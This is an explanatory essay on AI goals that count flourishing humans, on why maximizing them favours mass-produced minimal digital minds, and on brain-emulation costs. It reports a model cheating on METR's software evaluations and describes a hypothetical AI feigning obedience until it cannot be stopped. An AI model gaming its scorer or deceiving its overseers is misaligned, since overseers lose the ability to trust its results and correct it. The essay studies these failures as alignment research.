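# Population-count goals and the mass production of minimal minds

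## What a population-count goal is

A population-count goal scores an artificial intelligence (AI) system by how many beings pass a stated test. One example is "Maximize the number of flourishing humans." Philosophers and AI safety researchers use this goal and similar ones in thought experiments about how people specify what a machine should do. They ask which outcome would score highest if a very capable system pursued the goal exactly as written, and whether the people who wrote it would want that outcome. These thought experiments do not describe any deployed system.

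For each plan open to it, a maximizing system estimates how many things in the resulting world would pass as a flourishing human, and it picks the plan with the largest estimate. It gives no weight to anything that leaves the number unchanged. Most people who read the example picture healthy people with friends and work, born to parents and living for decades on something like the present Earth, and they assume that the people now alive will be among them. The wording requires none of this. A plan that replaced everyone alive today with a slightly larger number of new beings would score higher than a plan that kept everyone, provided the new beings passed. Each being that passes adds one to the score, whether it barely passes or has the best life any human has ever lived. The worry is that the system would therefore choose a world with enormous numbers of minimal minds, which are systems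 with only the features needed to pass or barely more.

### Why someone might write such a goal

The goal sounds benevolent, and flourishing is a target that researchers take seriously. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, connect AI alignment with human flourishing; the authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose that flourishing become "a governing objective function for AI systems". They describe each individual's flourishing along six dimensions (physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being) and then add across the population:

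F = Σ ωᵢFᵢ, for i = 1 to N

Here N is the size of the population, Fᵢ is the flourishing of individual i, and ωᵢ is a weight that lets society give more importance to some people's gains, such as those of the worst off. Someone who flourishes more adds more to the total, so it is not a head count. Ruan and colleagues also warn against giving a machine the total as a single number to maximize. They would ordinarily approve an AI intervention only if, among other conditions, no important dimension fell below an agreed threshold and no affected group suffered an unacceptable loss. A population-count goal roughly keeps N and drops the degrees of flourishing and the safeguards.

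A second attraction is that what remains is easy to measure. Psychologists already have questionnaires for flourishing. One that Ruan and colleagues build on asks people about their happiness, health, sense of purpose, character, relationships and money. Flourishing is a matter of degree, but a cut-off score on such a questionnaire classifies each person as flourishing or not, so the people who are flourishing can be counted.

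The count also seems to guard against extinction, which several similar goals do not. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, point out that an AI could meet the goal "make all people flourish" by killing everyone, since no one would be left who fails to flourish. They add that it could also kill people secretly until the few survivors, unaware of the killing, all flourish. Similarly, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, expect a powerful system with the goal of minimizing human suffering to find a painless way to kill all humans. A head count gives an empty world a score of zero and a world with few survivors a low score, so these strategies would fail. But if the test for who counts as human accepts computer models of people, a world without one living human body can still score very well.

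### The four parts of the goal

Written out, the score of a possible world w is

S(w) = Σ T(x)

where x runs over the separate beings in w, and T(x) equals 1 if x passes the test and 0 if it does not. The system has a limited stock R of resources. Each being uses up an amount c(x), so whatever population the system creates must satisfy Σ c(x) ≤ R. The two lines contain four parts that can each go wrong: the membership test T, the counting rule that produces the list of separate beings, the cost c, and the rule that turns the beings into a score, which in this case is plain addition with one point per head.

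The membership test is the rule the AI uses to decide whether something counts. Programmers may write the rule, or a system may learn it from examples labelled by people. Either way, it can include things that nobody would call a flourishing human and exclude beings who should count. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) gives a simple example, in which an AI trained to maximize the number of smiling humans finds that microscopic pictures of smiling humans satisfy its specification even better, and fills the solar system with them. The AI in this example counts correctly, but its membership test accepts pictures as smiling humans.

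A counting rule determines where one being ends and the next begins, and a poor rule lets a system raise the total without adding anyone. The question rarely arises for biological humans, who have separate bodies, but it arises immediately for software. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) notes that an exact copy of a mind might be a new person or might be another instance of the person who was copied. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, told participants to consider only digital minds with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's. Its designers also debated whether to specify how to tell one digital mind from another.

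The counting rule also has to specify a time frame, because "the number of flourishing humans" could mean the number alive at some moment or the number who ever live. Under the second reading, a system can raise its total by ending each life as soon as that life has been counted and starting another on the same hardware. Commercial pressure alone might produce something similar. Shulman and Bostrom describe how an operator could delete an outdated digital mind and immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition, which would result in very large numbers of short lives.

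Making a counted being and keeping it going takes matter, energy and computing time. The example goal does not mention these resources, but they determine which of the beings that pass its test the system can make in large numbers. Trouble comes when the goal's author sets the test with today's humans and today's resource requirements in mind, and a way to pass with far fewer resources turns up. Shulman and Bostrom give a hypothetical case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. At that rate, the energy that sustains one person for a year would sustain 120 digital minds for the same year, so if both pass the test, the head count favours digital minds by 120 to 1.

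Finally, simply counting people ignores how far each life exceeds the threshold for being counted and gives no priority to people who already exist. Someone writing the goal might try to fix this by adding up happiness instead. This leads to other extremes, such as hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible from given resources) and the repugnant conclusion, Derek Parfit's result that some vast population of lives barely worth living is better than a large population of excellent ones.

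### Digital minds

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, whether engineers copied it from a brain or built it from scratch. An emulation is the copied kind, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the technique may be decades away or may never work. Emulations matter in the thought experiment because they have a strong claim to count as human. Bostrom notes in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an intelligence made from a human template might inherit that person's motivations, although copying could also corrupt them. An instance is one running copy of a program, so one stored emulation could have a million instances at once.

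Passing a membership test does not make something a moral patient, which is a being whose interests matter for its own sake. The microscopic picture passes a careless test but has no interests. A moral patient can also fail the test, as a dog fails any test for being human. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it, with zero for a life neither good nor bad for that being. Some philosophers think welfare consists of pleasure, others of satisfied preferences, and others of a list of goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, which is what "flourishing" usually suggests. Shulman and Bostrom assume that an AI with the right architecture could be conscious, and they mention accounts on which a being could have moral status even without consciousness. A head count cannot show whether a world of minimal minds contains nobody at all or a great many real beings with very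 meagre lives, which would be different failures.

Digital minds make a population-count goal much more troublesome because engineers could copy and trim them. A new human takes nine months of pregnancy and years of care. Shulman and Bostrom point out that anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, so a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of one lifetime as a human population would in centuries. They also expect the hardware for a digital mind to become much cheaper than the upkeep of a brain and body. Because computer clocks already run millions of times faster than neurons fire, they infer that humanlike digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people do, given enough hardware.

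Trimming means removing whatever the test does not check. This hardly works with biological humans. A maximizer could house people more densely and feed them more plainly, but anyone who goes without food, warmth or air dies and is no longer counted. The body's needs set a minimum for c(x), so as long as only biological humans pass the test, a maximizer would at worst produce a very crowded planet of more or less recognizable people. Once software can pass, the minimum drops to whatever the test itself requires.

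None of this makes digital minds bad. Shulman and Bostrom think they could live without pain or disease and have richer lives than ours. Anyone writing a population-count goal should worry about which digital minds the count would favour.

### Perverse instantiation and the bliss loop

The wider problem is usually called perverse instantiation, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). It occurs when an AI satisfies the criteria of its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. Bostrom's first example is the goal "make us smile", which an AI could achieve by paralyzing people's facial muscles into permanent grins. If the programmers then forbade direct interference with the muscles, the AI could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them.

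Bostrom doubts that programmers could prevent failures just by specifying the goal with enough care. A commentary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, calls the natural response that more careful specification would work the "careful programming objection." Bostrom's sequence of patches illustrates why he doubts it. Each patch excludes a failure that someone has thought of, but a more capable searcher may find one that nobody has.

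Another reply is that a system clever enough to do any of this would know what its programmers meant. Bostrom grants that it might. But its final goal is to make us smile, or to make us happy, and the programmers' intentions matter to it only where knowing them helps with that goal. For example, it might study them in order to look obedient until nobody could stop it. Bostrom's answer relies on his orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

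Not everyone accepts this account of perverse instantiation. In *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one participant argued that if an AI cannot correctly understand an instruction to make ten paperclips "without disturbing the world", we have no reason to think it understands "make ten paperclips" either. Aliman and Kester designed an ethical framework to prevent perverse instantiation, but they agree with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that it is probably not a general truth about machine intelligence. The objection seems right about systems that take instructions in ordinary language and act on their best guess at the speaker's intention, which fit the thought experiment less well than a system with a fixed numerical objective. It is weaker when someone has already fixed a population-count goal as the objective, because the trouble then comes from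 the words the author chose. A system could understand "flourishing human" as well as any philosopher and still meet borderline cases that the phrase does not settle.

The example closest to a population count starts from the goal "make us happy". Electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains would satisfy it, but Bostrom considers them relatively inefficient. More plausibly, the AI would upload our minds to a computer as high-fidelity emulations and give them the digital equivalent of a drug. It would then record one minute of the resulting ecstasy, which Bostrom calls a bliss loop, and replay it forever on fast computers. Bostrom adds a condition: "Provided that the resulting digital minds counted as 'us'". If they did not, the AI would have made something else happy, or perhaps nothing, and would not have met its goal.

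Under "make us happy", each recording has to stand for an existing person. A population-count goal such as "maximize the number of flourishing humans" requires only that each recording pass as a flourishing human, so the number of recordings isn't tied to the number of people who have ever lived. Muehlhauser and Helm had already described a similar world, in which an AI that maximizes pleasure would use all available resources to make identical copies of "the smallest possible mind", each in an endless loop of the most pleasurable experience possible.

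Requiring "flourishing" does rule out some cases. A drugged minute on repeat would fail a serious test because it includes no friendships and achieves nothing. Aliman and Kester make much the same point about Bostrom's grins and electrodes, which they think could not plausibly meet a standard of well-being that includes positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. A test with all five components would increase the resources needed for each pass, but the AI would still gain by finding whatever has all five and uses the fewest resources. The result may look very little like a typical human life. This is an example of what AI safety writers call edge instantiation, the tendency of a maximum to lie at an extreme of the options.

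## Why the highest score goes to the smallest unit that passes

An AI with a fixed stock of resources gets the largest count by spending as little as possible on each being. Let m be the cost of the cheapest thing that passes the membership test. Every being in the count costs at least m, so n beings cost at least n × m. The whole population has to fit within the budget R, which gives

n × m ≤ R, and therefore n ≤ R / m

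The AI can reach this limit, rounded down to a whole number, by making only copies of the design that needs the fewest resources, provided the counting rule treats copies as separate beings. If a population includes a being that needs more, the AI can replace it with a copy of that design, which frees resources without changing the count. After enough replacements, the AI has freed enough resources to make one more being.

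The same reasoning applies to the features of a single being. Suppose a design passes the test and has a sense of smell that takes 5 percent of the resources each being uses. The test does not check for smell, so the design still passes without it, and the same total resources support about 5.3 percent more beings. The AI has the same reason to remove every other feature that uses resources and that the test does not require. Some untested features survive because they save at least as many resources as they use. Memory might stay, for example, if a mind without it needed more computing time to pass the test. "Smallest" is therefore shorthand for "using the fewest resources", although the two usually go together.

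The maximum count depends only on whichever passing thing takes the fewest resources to make. A test could classify every person, animal and program on Earth correctly and still accept something nobody has built yet that takes very few resources, and a maximizer would then mass-produce that thing. The share of cases a test gets right is therefore a poor predictor of what a maximizer would do with it.

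### An example with three kinds of mind

This example uses invented numbers to show how large the effect can be. Suppose the AI has a budget of 1,000,000 units and knows how to make a full emulation of a human brain (A), a stripped-down emulation (B) and a minimal experiencer (C), which has a faint pleasant experience and does almost nothing else.

| Kind of mind | Cost of each | Welfare of each | Number the budget buys |
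|---|---|---|---|
| A, full emulation | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| B, stripped emulation | 10 | 2 | 100,000 |
| C, minimal experiencer | 1 | 0.5 | 1,000,000 |

If only A passes the test, the AI can make at most 1,000 beings. If B also passes, the AI makes 100,000 stripped emulations and no full ones. If C passes too, it makes a million minimal experiencers and nothing else. Keeping one full emulation would then use the resources for 1,000 minimal experiencers and lower the score by 999.

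The AI would make the same choice if C's welfare were 0.001 instead of 0.5.

Tightening the test a little does not help much. Suppose the programmers add a requirement that C fails, and the AI finds a slightly modified version that passes and uses 1.1 units of the budget. The budget is then enough for 909,090 of the modified version. The AI's score falls by about 9 percent, and the world looks almost the same as before. To get back to full emulations, the programmers would have to exclude everything that uses less of the budget than A.

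Doubt about whether minimal minds count offers little protection either. A learned test often produces a probability instead of a yes or no, and an AI that maximizes the expected count would then favour whatever has the highest probability of passing per unit of resources. If C had only a 1 percent chance of counting as a flourishing human, a million copies of C would still have an expected count of 10,000, ten times the count from full emulations that are certain to pass. If B is also certain to pass, C would need more than a 10 percent chance to have the highest expected count.

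### What happens to everything a goal leaves out

A more general model gives a similar result for goals unrelated to head counts. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. They call the robot's goal a proxy because it stands in for what the person wants.

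One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximize revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation, the designers' overall utility rises at first, then levels off and falls as the system takes resources away from diversity and well-being. The same eventually happens with every other pair of attributes they could have chosen.

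The model assumes that a state of the world s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute, and that each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ. A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that increases strictly with every attribute, so more of anything uses up some of what the world can provide. The person's utility U rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it includes. The robot changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, and eventually raises the proxy to its highest feasible value.

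Theorem 1 concerns the case in which this process settles at some final state s*. For every attribute k that the proxy does not mention,

sₖ* = bₖ

Every unmentioned attribute ends at its lower bound. To see why, suppose some unmentioned attribute k ended above its lower bound. The robot could then reduce k slightly. Because C increases with every attribute, this would free some resources, which the robot could use to raise a mentioned attribute j by a small amount. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy score, so s* could not have been the state where the robot finished optimizing.

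Theorem 1 does not imply that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that it may even be optimal. If the lowest possible level of an attribute is comfortable, the person may lose little when the robot reduces the attribute to that level.

Their second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss. For every level of utility u, however low, the set of feasible states at least as good as u must be compact, which means that it includes its own boundary and does not extend to infinity. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than u. If that holds, and at least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough lower bound, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves the person with utility no higher than u. Conversely, without compactness, this guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy.

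Compactness fails if the person would keep trading one attribute for another without limit at a constant rate. Diminishing returns tend to produce compactness. A website's designers might gladly give up some diversity for the first increase in revenue, but each further increase is worth less to them, and eventually the trade makes them worse off. The robot keeps trading past that point because its proxy has no term for diversity.

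This applies to a head count only by analogy. In the model, the attributes vary continuously and the proxy rises smoothly, whereas a head count rises in whole numbers and a membership test can switch from no to yes at a single point. The model also has a fixed list of attributes, while a population-count goal lets the AI decide how many beings exist to have attributes. The R / m limit applies to the head count directly, without the model. The theorems add a reason to expect the same pressure on goals that mention several good things and omit others.

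Theorem 2 also fits minimal minds less well than Theorem 1 does. Many features of a mind, such as memory and friendships, cannot fall below zero, so losing all of them would be a great but limited loss. Suffering, however, might have no obvious limit. If relieving pain takes resources and the test does not check for pain, the goal gives the AI no reason to relieve it.

### The smallest smiles

The microscopic pictures of smiling humans described earlier closely resemble an example from an early exchange about AI goals. To make humans happy, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI safety, replied that a powerful system with this goal would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces.

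The faces in Yudkowsky's reply are tiny because the score depends on how many there are. If the faces are solid and keep their proportions, halving their diameter cuts the material in each to an eighth, so the same matter makes eight times as many. The AI's score rises each time it shrinks the faces, until they are too small to pass as smiles.

This is a standard example of edge instantiation, which differs from ordinary ambiguity. "Smile" covers many things, including a grin in a photograph and the curve on a cartoon face, and someone who picked one at random would usually get something fairly normal. A maximizer looks for whichever of the accepted things scores highest, and that is much more likely to be strange. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the broader point that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values. With smiles,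 the AI maximizes the number and is free to change the size.

### RNA and programs under selection for number

Biologists and computer scientists have observed something similar in systems that have no goals. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, asked what would happen if RNA molecules only had to "multiply, with the biological proviso that they do so as rapidly as possible". The University of Illinois group put RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, in a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and the building blocks for new RNA. After 20 minutes they transferred a small sample to a fresh tube, and they repeated this 74 times, gradually shortening the interval to 5 minutes so that the molecules that finished copying first would take over.

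In nature, the virus's RNA needs genes for its protein coat and for parts of the copying enzyme. In the tube, the experimenters supplied the enzyme and no molecule needed a coat, so these genes only made copying slower. No RNA that could still produce viruses appeared after the fourth transfer. By the 74th, the molecule had lost 83 percent of its original length. According to a later review, *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, it had lost all three of its original genes but kept the sequence that the enzyme recognizes. Recognition by the enzyme played the role that the test plays in the head count, and the molecule kept little beyond what it needed to pass.

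The final version produced new molecules 15 times as fast as the original, partly because it was shorter. At 17 percent of the original length, it would have multiplied about six times as fast if the enzyme had assembled RNA at the same rate. The enzyme also assembled the short version 2.6 times as fast, which accounts for the rest of the increase.

Popular accounts often say that the RNA shrank from about 4,500 bases to 218 in 74 generations. The review *Viruses and Evolution* gives a starting length of 4,217 and the same final length. The original group's papers report a smaller reduction. The 1967 paper gives a loss of 83 percent, and Levisohn and Spiegelman's *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules* (1969) reports that 550 of about 3,600 bases remained. The 74 "generations" were transfers between tubes, each of which allowed time for several rounds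 of copying.

The 1969 experiments also suggest that the shrinking slows once most of the unnecessary material has gone. Levisohn and Spiegelman selected for RNA that could multiply when one of its building blocks was scarce. Under those conditions, one new variant doubled in 1.16 minutes, compared with 1.81 minutes for an earlier one. The two were about the same length, so the improvement must have come from something other than further shortening, perhaps from how the molecule folded and interacted with the enzyme.

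The biologist Thomas Ray found a comparable effect in software. He built a virtual computer called Tierra, in which short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Tierra introduces random errors, and when the memory is nearly full it deletes programs, generally the older ones and those that make more mistakes. Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions and did nothing but copy itself. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* reports that the smallest self-copying descendant had 22 instructions. It copied itself in 146 processor cycles, compared with 839 for the original. In other runs, the programs stopped shrinking at 27 and 30 instructions, even when Ray let the runs continue for much longer.

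The programs shrank because Ray gave each one the same amount of processor time per turn, which favoured short programs because they had fewer instructions to copy. Ray could also give each program time in proportion to its length, which removed the advantage. In long runs under this second rule, the programs stayed at around 80 instructions for a while and then abruptly grew to between 400 and 800. In one run where he favoured large programs, they grew past 23,000 instructions. Competition to multiply therefore makes units smaller when being larger slows their copying, but not by itself.

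Tierra also produced programs that the simple R / m calculation does not handle. One had only 45 instructions and no code for copying itself, so it ran the copying code of its neighbours. These parasites did well while there were enough hosts nearby, but when hosts became scarce, most could no longer reproduce and died off. The calculation assumes that a being needs the same amount of resources no matter what surrounds it. If a mind uses few resources but relies on minds that use more to keep it running, copies of it alone could not fill all the available capacity.

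Results from a second version of the programming language show why the resources a program uses matter more than its size. Ray (1995), in *Complex Structures*, started with an 82-instruction program and obtained descendants with as few as 23 instructions within 400 generations. One 24-instruction program needed 95 processor cycles to copy itself, while the faster of the 23-instruction programs whose efficiency he lists needed about 114. The longer program was faster because its more elaborate copying loop did more work on each pass. A maximizer with a limited supply of processor time would choose the 24-instruction program.

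Neither experiment involved planning. RNA molecules and Tierra programs do not represent the number of their copies or try to increase it. Random changes produce variants, and those that multiply faster become more common. Each intermediate version also has to work well enough to be copied, which helps explain why some Tierra runs ended at 30 instructions while others reached 22. An AI that plans could compare finished designs, skip intermediate versions that would not work, and build the one that takes the fewest resources to make. It could also design the factory that makes them, whereas the molecules and programs had to take part in their own reproduction.

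This may make a planner better at finding the unit that needs the fewest resources, but the experiments do not establish that any AI would plan this way. They support the narrower claim that a process that rewards number and penalizes size can remove even functions that were essential in the original setting, as when the virus lost its ability to make new viruses within a few transfers.

### Passing the scorer without doing the task

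A 2026 test of an AI system gives more direct evidence that a system can pass a check without doing the intended work. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a set of software tasks and tried to estimate how long a task it could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software for running models as agents.

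The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that this rule gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Counting the same runs as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. R&D World gives a third estimate of 71 hours, which METR obtained by discarding the runs. The confidence interval for that estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, partly because discarding the runs removed the data for several long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

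OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication, which is a reason for some caution, although OpenAI had no obvious interest in exaggerating a high rate of cheating. The result shows that a capable system can find ways to satisfy a scorer that the people who set the task would reject, often enough to make the score hard to interpret. Its bearing on population-count goals is limited, because it does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol looked for the way to pass that used the fewest resources, and the system was not trying to create as many of anything as it could. But a membership test would have to withstand the same kind of search, by a system with far more to gain from each weakness.

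### When the cheapest unit does not take over

The R / m limit is simple arithmetic, but a real system might not get near it, and getting near it might not be a disaster. An AI with weak search abilities may never discover the smallest unit that passes. It might instead do what its programmers had in mind, such as helping people live longer, because that is the best plan it can find. This is reassuring only while its abilities stay limited. A system that makes people smile by telling jokes may have the same goal as one that would make microscopic smiling faces, and its behaviour could change once it gains the tools to make them.

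A fixed resource requirement for each being also weakens the pressure to make minds smaller. Suppose that every being in the earlier example needs an additional 1,000 units regardless of its mind, perhaps because the test requires each one to have its own physical body. A now needs 2,000 units, B needs 1,010 and C needs 1,001. The same budget produces 500 full emulations, 990 stripped ones or 999 minimal experiencers. C still gives the highest count, but its advantage over A has fallen from 1,000 times to about twice as many beings, and it beats B by only nine. Even a small reward for the quality of each life could now change the AI's choice. Most of this protection disappears if the AI can avoid the fixed requirement, for example by using a plastic shell that takes few resources to make as the body.

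The calculation also changes when more than one resource is scarce. Suppose an AI has 100 units of energy and 100 units of memory. One design uses 1 unit of energy and 3 of memory, and another uses 3 of energy and 1 of memory. The AI could make 33 beings with either design alone, or 50 by building 25 of each. A maximizer might therefore produce a few kinds of being instead of one. The beings would be little better off, since the AI would still remove anything that used a scarce resource without helping them pass.

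A test that required enough of everything people value would remove most of the harm. In the example, only A would pass. The AI would still make the beings that needed the fewest resources, but those beings would have good lives. Writing such a test may not be feasible, because the things people value seem to be many and complex, and Theorem 1 suggests that the AI would drive anything left off the list to its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people could sometimes do better by updating an incomplete goal as the world changes. Another option is to give the AI a goal that it can satisfy without maximizing. With a fixed test and a goal of maximizing the count, the outcome depends on how few resources a mind needs to pass.

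## How a mind can be made cheaper to run

The largest possible head count is R / m, so it depends heavily on how low m, the resources used by the least demanding thing that passes, could go. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI with the goal of filling the universe with hedonium, which reduces the resources each mind uses so that it can produce more pleasure in total. It might run only the brain's reward circuitry and leave out memory, perception, language and executive function (the ability to plan and to control one's own behaviour). It might simulate the mind in less detail, ignoring low-level processes inside neurons. It might replace frequently repeated computations with a lookup table of answers worked out in advance. Or it might have many minds share most of the machinery that runs them.

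Bostrom's AI takes only shortcuts that preserve pleasure as the AI defines it. An AI with a population-count goal could take any shortcut whose result still passes its membership test. It could also save resources by giving each mind a simpler simulated world or a shorter life, two methods this passage does not mention.

### How much computation a human brain needs

Nobody knows how much computation a human emulation would take. Researchers usually estimate it in floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single addition, multiplication or similar step. AI Impacts (2015) collected published estimates for the brain, which ranged from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second.

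Much of this spread comes from disagreement about how much detail matters. In 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, published a roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom for emulating whole brains. It distinguishes eleven levels of detail. Five appear here, with the computation each would need to run a human brain in real time.

| Level of detail | What the computer keeps track of | Operations per second |
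|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neurons | When each neuron fires, and the state of its connections | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron | 10²² |
| Metabolism | The same, plus concentrations of chemicals in each compartment | 10²⁵ |
| Single molecules | The position of every molecule | 10⁴³ |

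Each estimate is the number of things to simulate, times the operations each one needs per update, times the number of updates per second. At the level of populations, the roadmap assumes 10¹³ connections, one operation for each, and 100 updates per second, which gives 10¹⁵ operations per second. For electrophysiology, it assumes 10¹⁵ compartments, 1,000 operations for each, and 10,000 updates per second, which gives 10²².

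In an informal poll at the workshop that led to the roadmap, most participants expected an emulation to need a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolism. Even within that range, estimates of the computing power required differ by a factor of ten million.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how much computation would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough with the right software, and he considered estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. He gave less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. In 2020, a graphics processor costing about $10,000 could perform around 10¹⁴ operations per second, so ten of them could have reached 10¹⁵, although a working system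 would also need enough memory and fast enough connections between its parts.

These estimates imply very different values of m. If a membership test requires only human-level abilities, Carlsmith's figure is more relevant, though even that may be too high. As he points out, the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's way. If the test requires a faithful working copy of a brain, and electrophysiology is the right level of detail, each being would need ten million times as much computation as his figure.

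### Leaving out faculties

Leaving out a faculty saves the computation it would have used, but the number of neurons removed is a poor guide to how much. The cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, has about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or 80 percent (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*). But the computation depends mainly on the number of synapses, the connections between neurons. A Japanese team's simulation of a human-sized cerebellum had 5.4 trillion synapses, whereas the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 164 trillion. On those figures, leaving out the cerebellum would save only about 3 percent of the computation that the two regions need together.

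Leaving out the neocortex, on which language, perception and planning heavily depend, would save a lot of computation. The human brain has fewer than a billion neurons outside the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum, and they include much of the circuitry associated with reward. An AI that ran only those regions would have to simulate roughly one in 86 of the brain's neurons. The resulting mind, if it was one, could not recognize a friend or look forward to anything. It would pass a test that only measured activity in reward circuits, but a conversation or a questionnaire about flourishing would immediately reveal that it lacked language.

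Reward circuitry running alone might feel nothing. Pleasure might depend on memory to hold an experience together for more than an instant, on attention to make the experience conscious, or on a sense of self for whom the experience is pleasant. If so, an AI that removed these functions to save resources might also remove the pleasure it was supposed to produce.

The evidence on this is thin. *Correcting a misconception*, a forum post by a medical student, points out that a person without a cerebellum can be perfectly conscious. A commenter on the post describes a woman who was born without one, which went unnoticed until she had a brain scan. She was clumsy as a child but could walk unaided and speak intelligibly by the age of seven. The commenter attributes this to her neocortex taking over the cerebellum's functions. Her case therefore shows that people can do without a large piece of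 brain tissue, but not that they can do without a faculty.

The post also cites people with hardly any cortex who show some of the behaviour we associate with consciousness. Another participant considered this weak evidence because language models show some of that behaviour too. Memory loss is more directly relevant. People with severe amnesia can still enjoy a meal or a piece of music, so pleasure probably does not require lasting memories. But they keep the short-term memory needed to follow a tune, and their attention and sense of self are often largely intact, so their cases do not show that pleasure could exist without any of these.

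If pleasure needs memory, a few seconds of memory might be enough, and the AI could still leave out the memory of a childhood.

### Simulating at a coarser grain

Researchers who simulate brains already choose between neuron models that need different amounts of computation. One of the simplest, leaky integrate-and-fire, adds up a neuron's inputs, lets the total slowly drain away, and produces a spike whenever the total passes a threshold. It takes about 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model also calculates the flow of sodium and potassium through the cell membrane, and it often takes tens of times as many operations, from a few hundred to well over a thousand per simulated millisecond. The simpler model, however, misses some things that real neurons do, such as firing in rapid bursts.

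Whether a coarser simulation of a brain loses anything important depends on what the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap calls scale separation. A program that emulates an old computer can ignore the electric currents in the original chips, because the chips' logic does not depend on the currents' exact behaviour. In a turbulent fluid, small movements affect large ones, so nobody can predict the large ones while ignoring the small. If the brain resembles the computer at some scale, an AI could leave out everything below that scale and still run the same mind. Otherwise, the coarse version would be a different system that behaves similarly for a while. One reason to doubt that fine detail can be left out is that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it has sensed.

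A coarser simulation would probably lose individuality before it lost general human behaviour. The roadmap treats emulating the full range of typical human behaviour as an easier target than preserving a particular person's memories and skills. One workshop participant thought that capturing an individual would require at least the spiking level, and others thought it would require electrophysiology. A widow talking to a coarse copy of her husband might notice errors that a stranger would miss. If an AI's goal counts "humans" without saying which ones, the AI has no reason to spend extra computation on preserving individuality.

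A coarse simulation can leave out a lot of biology and still match experiments well. As Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 127,000 neurons of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, using leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and the fly's mapped connections. They adjusted only one number, which set the strength of every synapse. The simulated neurons stayed silent unless stimulated, and the model left out direct electrical connections between them. Its predictions matched 91 percent of 164 experimental results, mainly about feeding and cleaning the antennae. The model also treated dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, as just another signal that excites the next neuron. It would pass a membership test built from the same experiments, but that test wouldn't check the chemistry that might matter most for whether a fly enjoys its food.

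Later emulations may need less computing power to run than the first successful one. According to the roadmap, early emulations will probably include more detail than later ones, because researchers will not yet know what they can safely leave out.

### Stored answers and shared machinery

A lookup table saves computing time by using memory. Some simulations of Hodgkin–Huxley neurons already use such tables for mathematical functions that they would otherwise calculate at every step. The method works well for small calculations that recur often, but the table doubles in size with each added on–off input. A table covering every combination of 300 such inputs would need 2³⁰⁰ entries, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An AI could therefore store results for calculations that a mind repeats often, but not for everything a person might encounter.

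Sometimes it makes sense to use more computation to save memory. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich did not have the roughly 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strength of every synapse in his brain simulation, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

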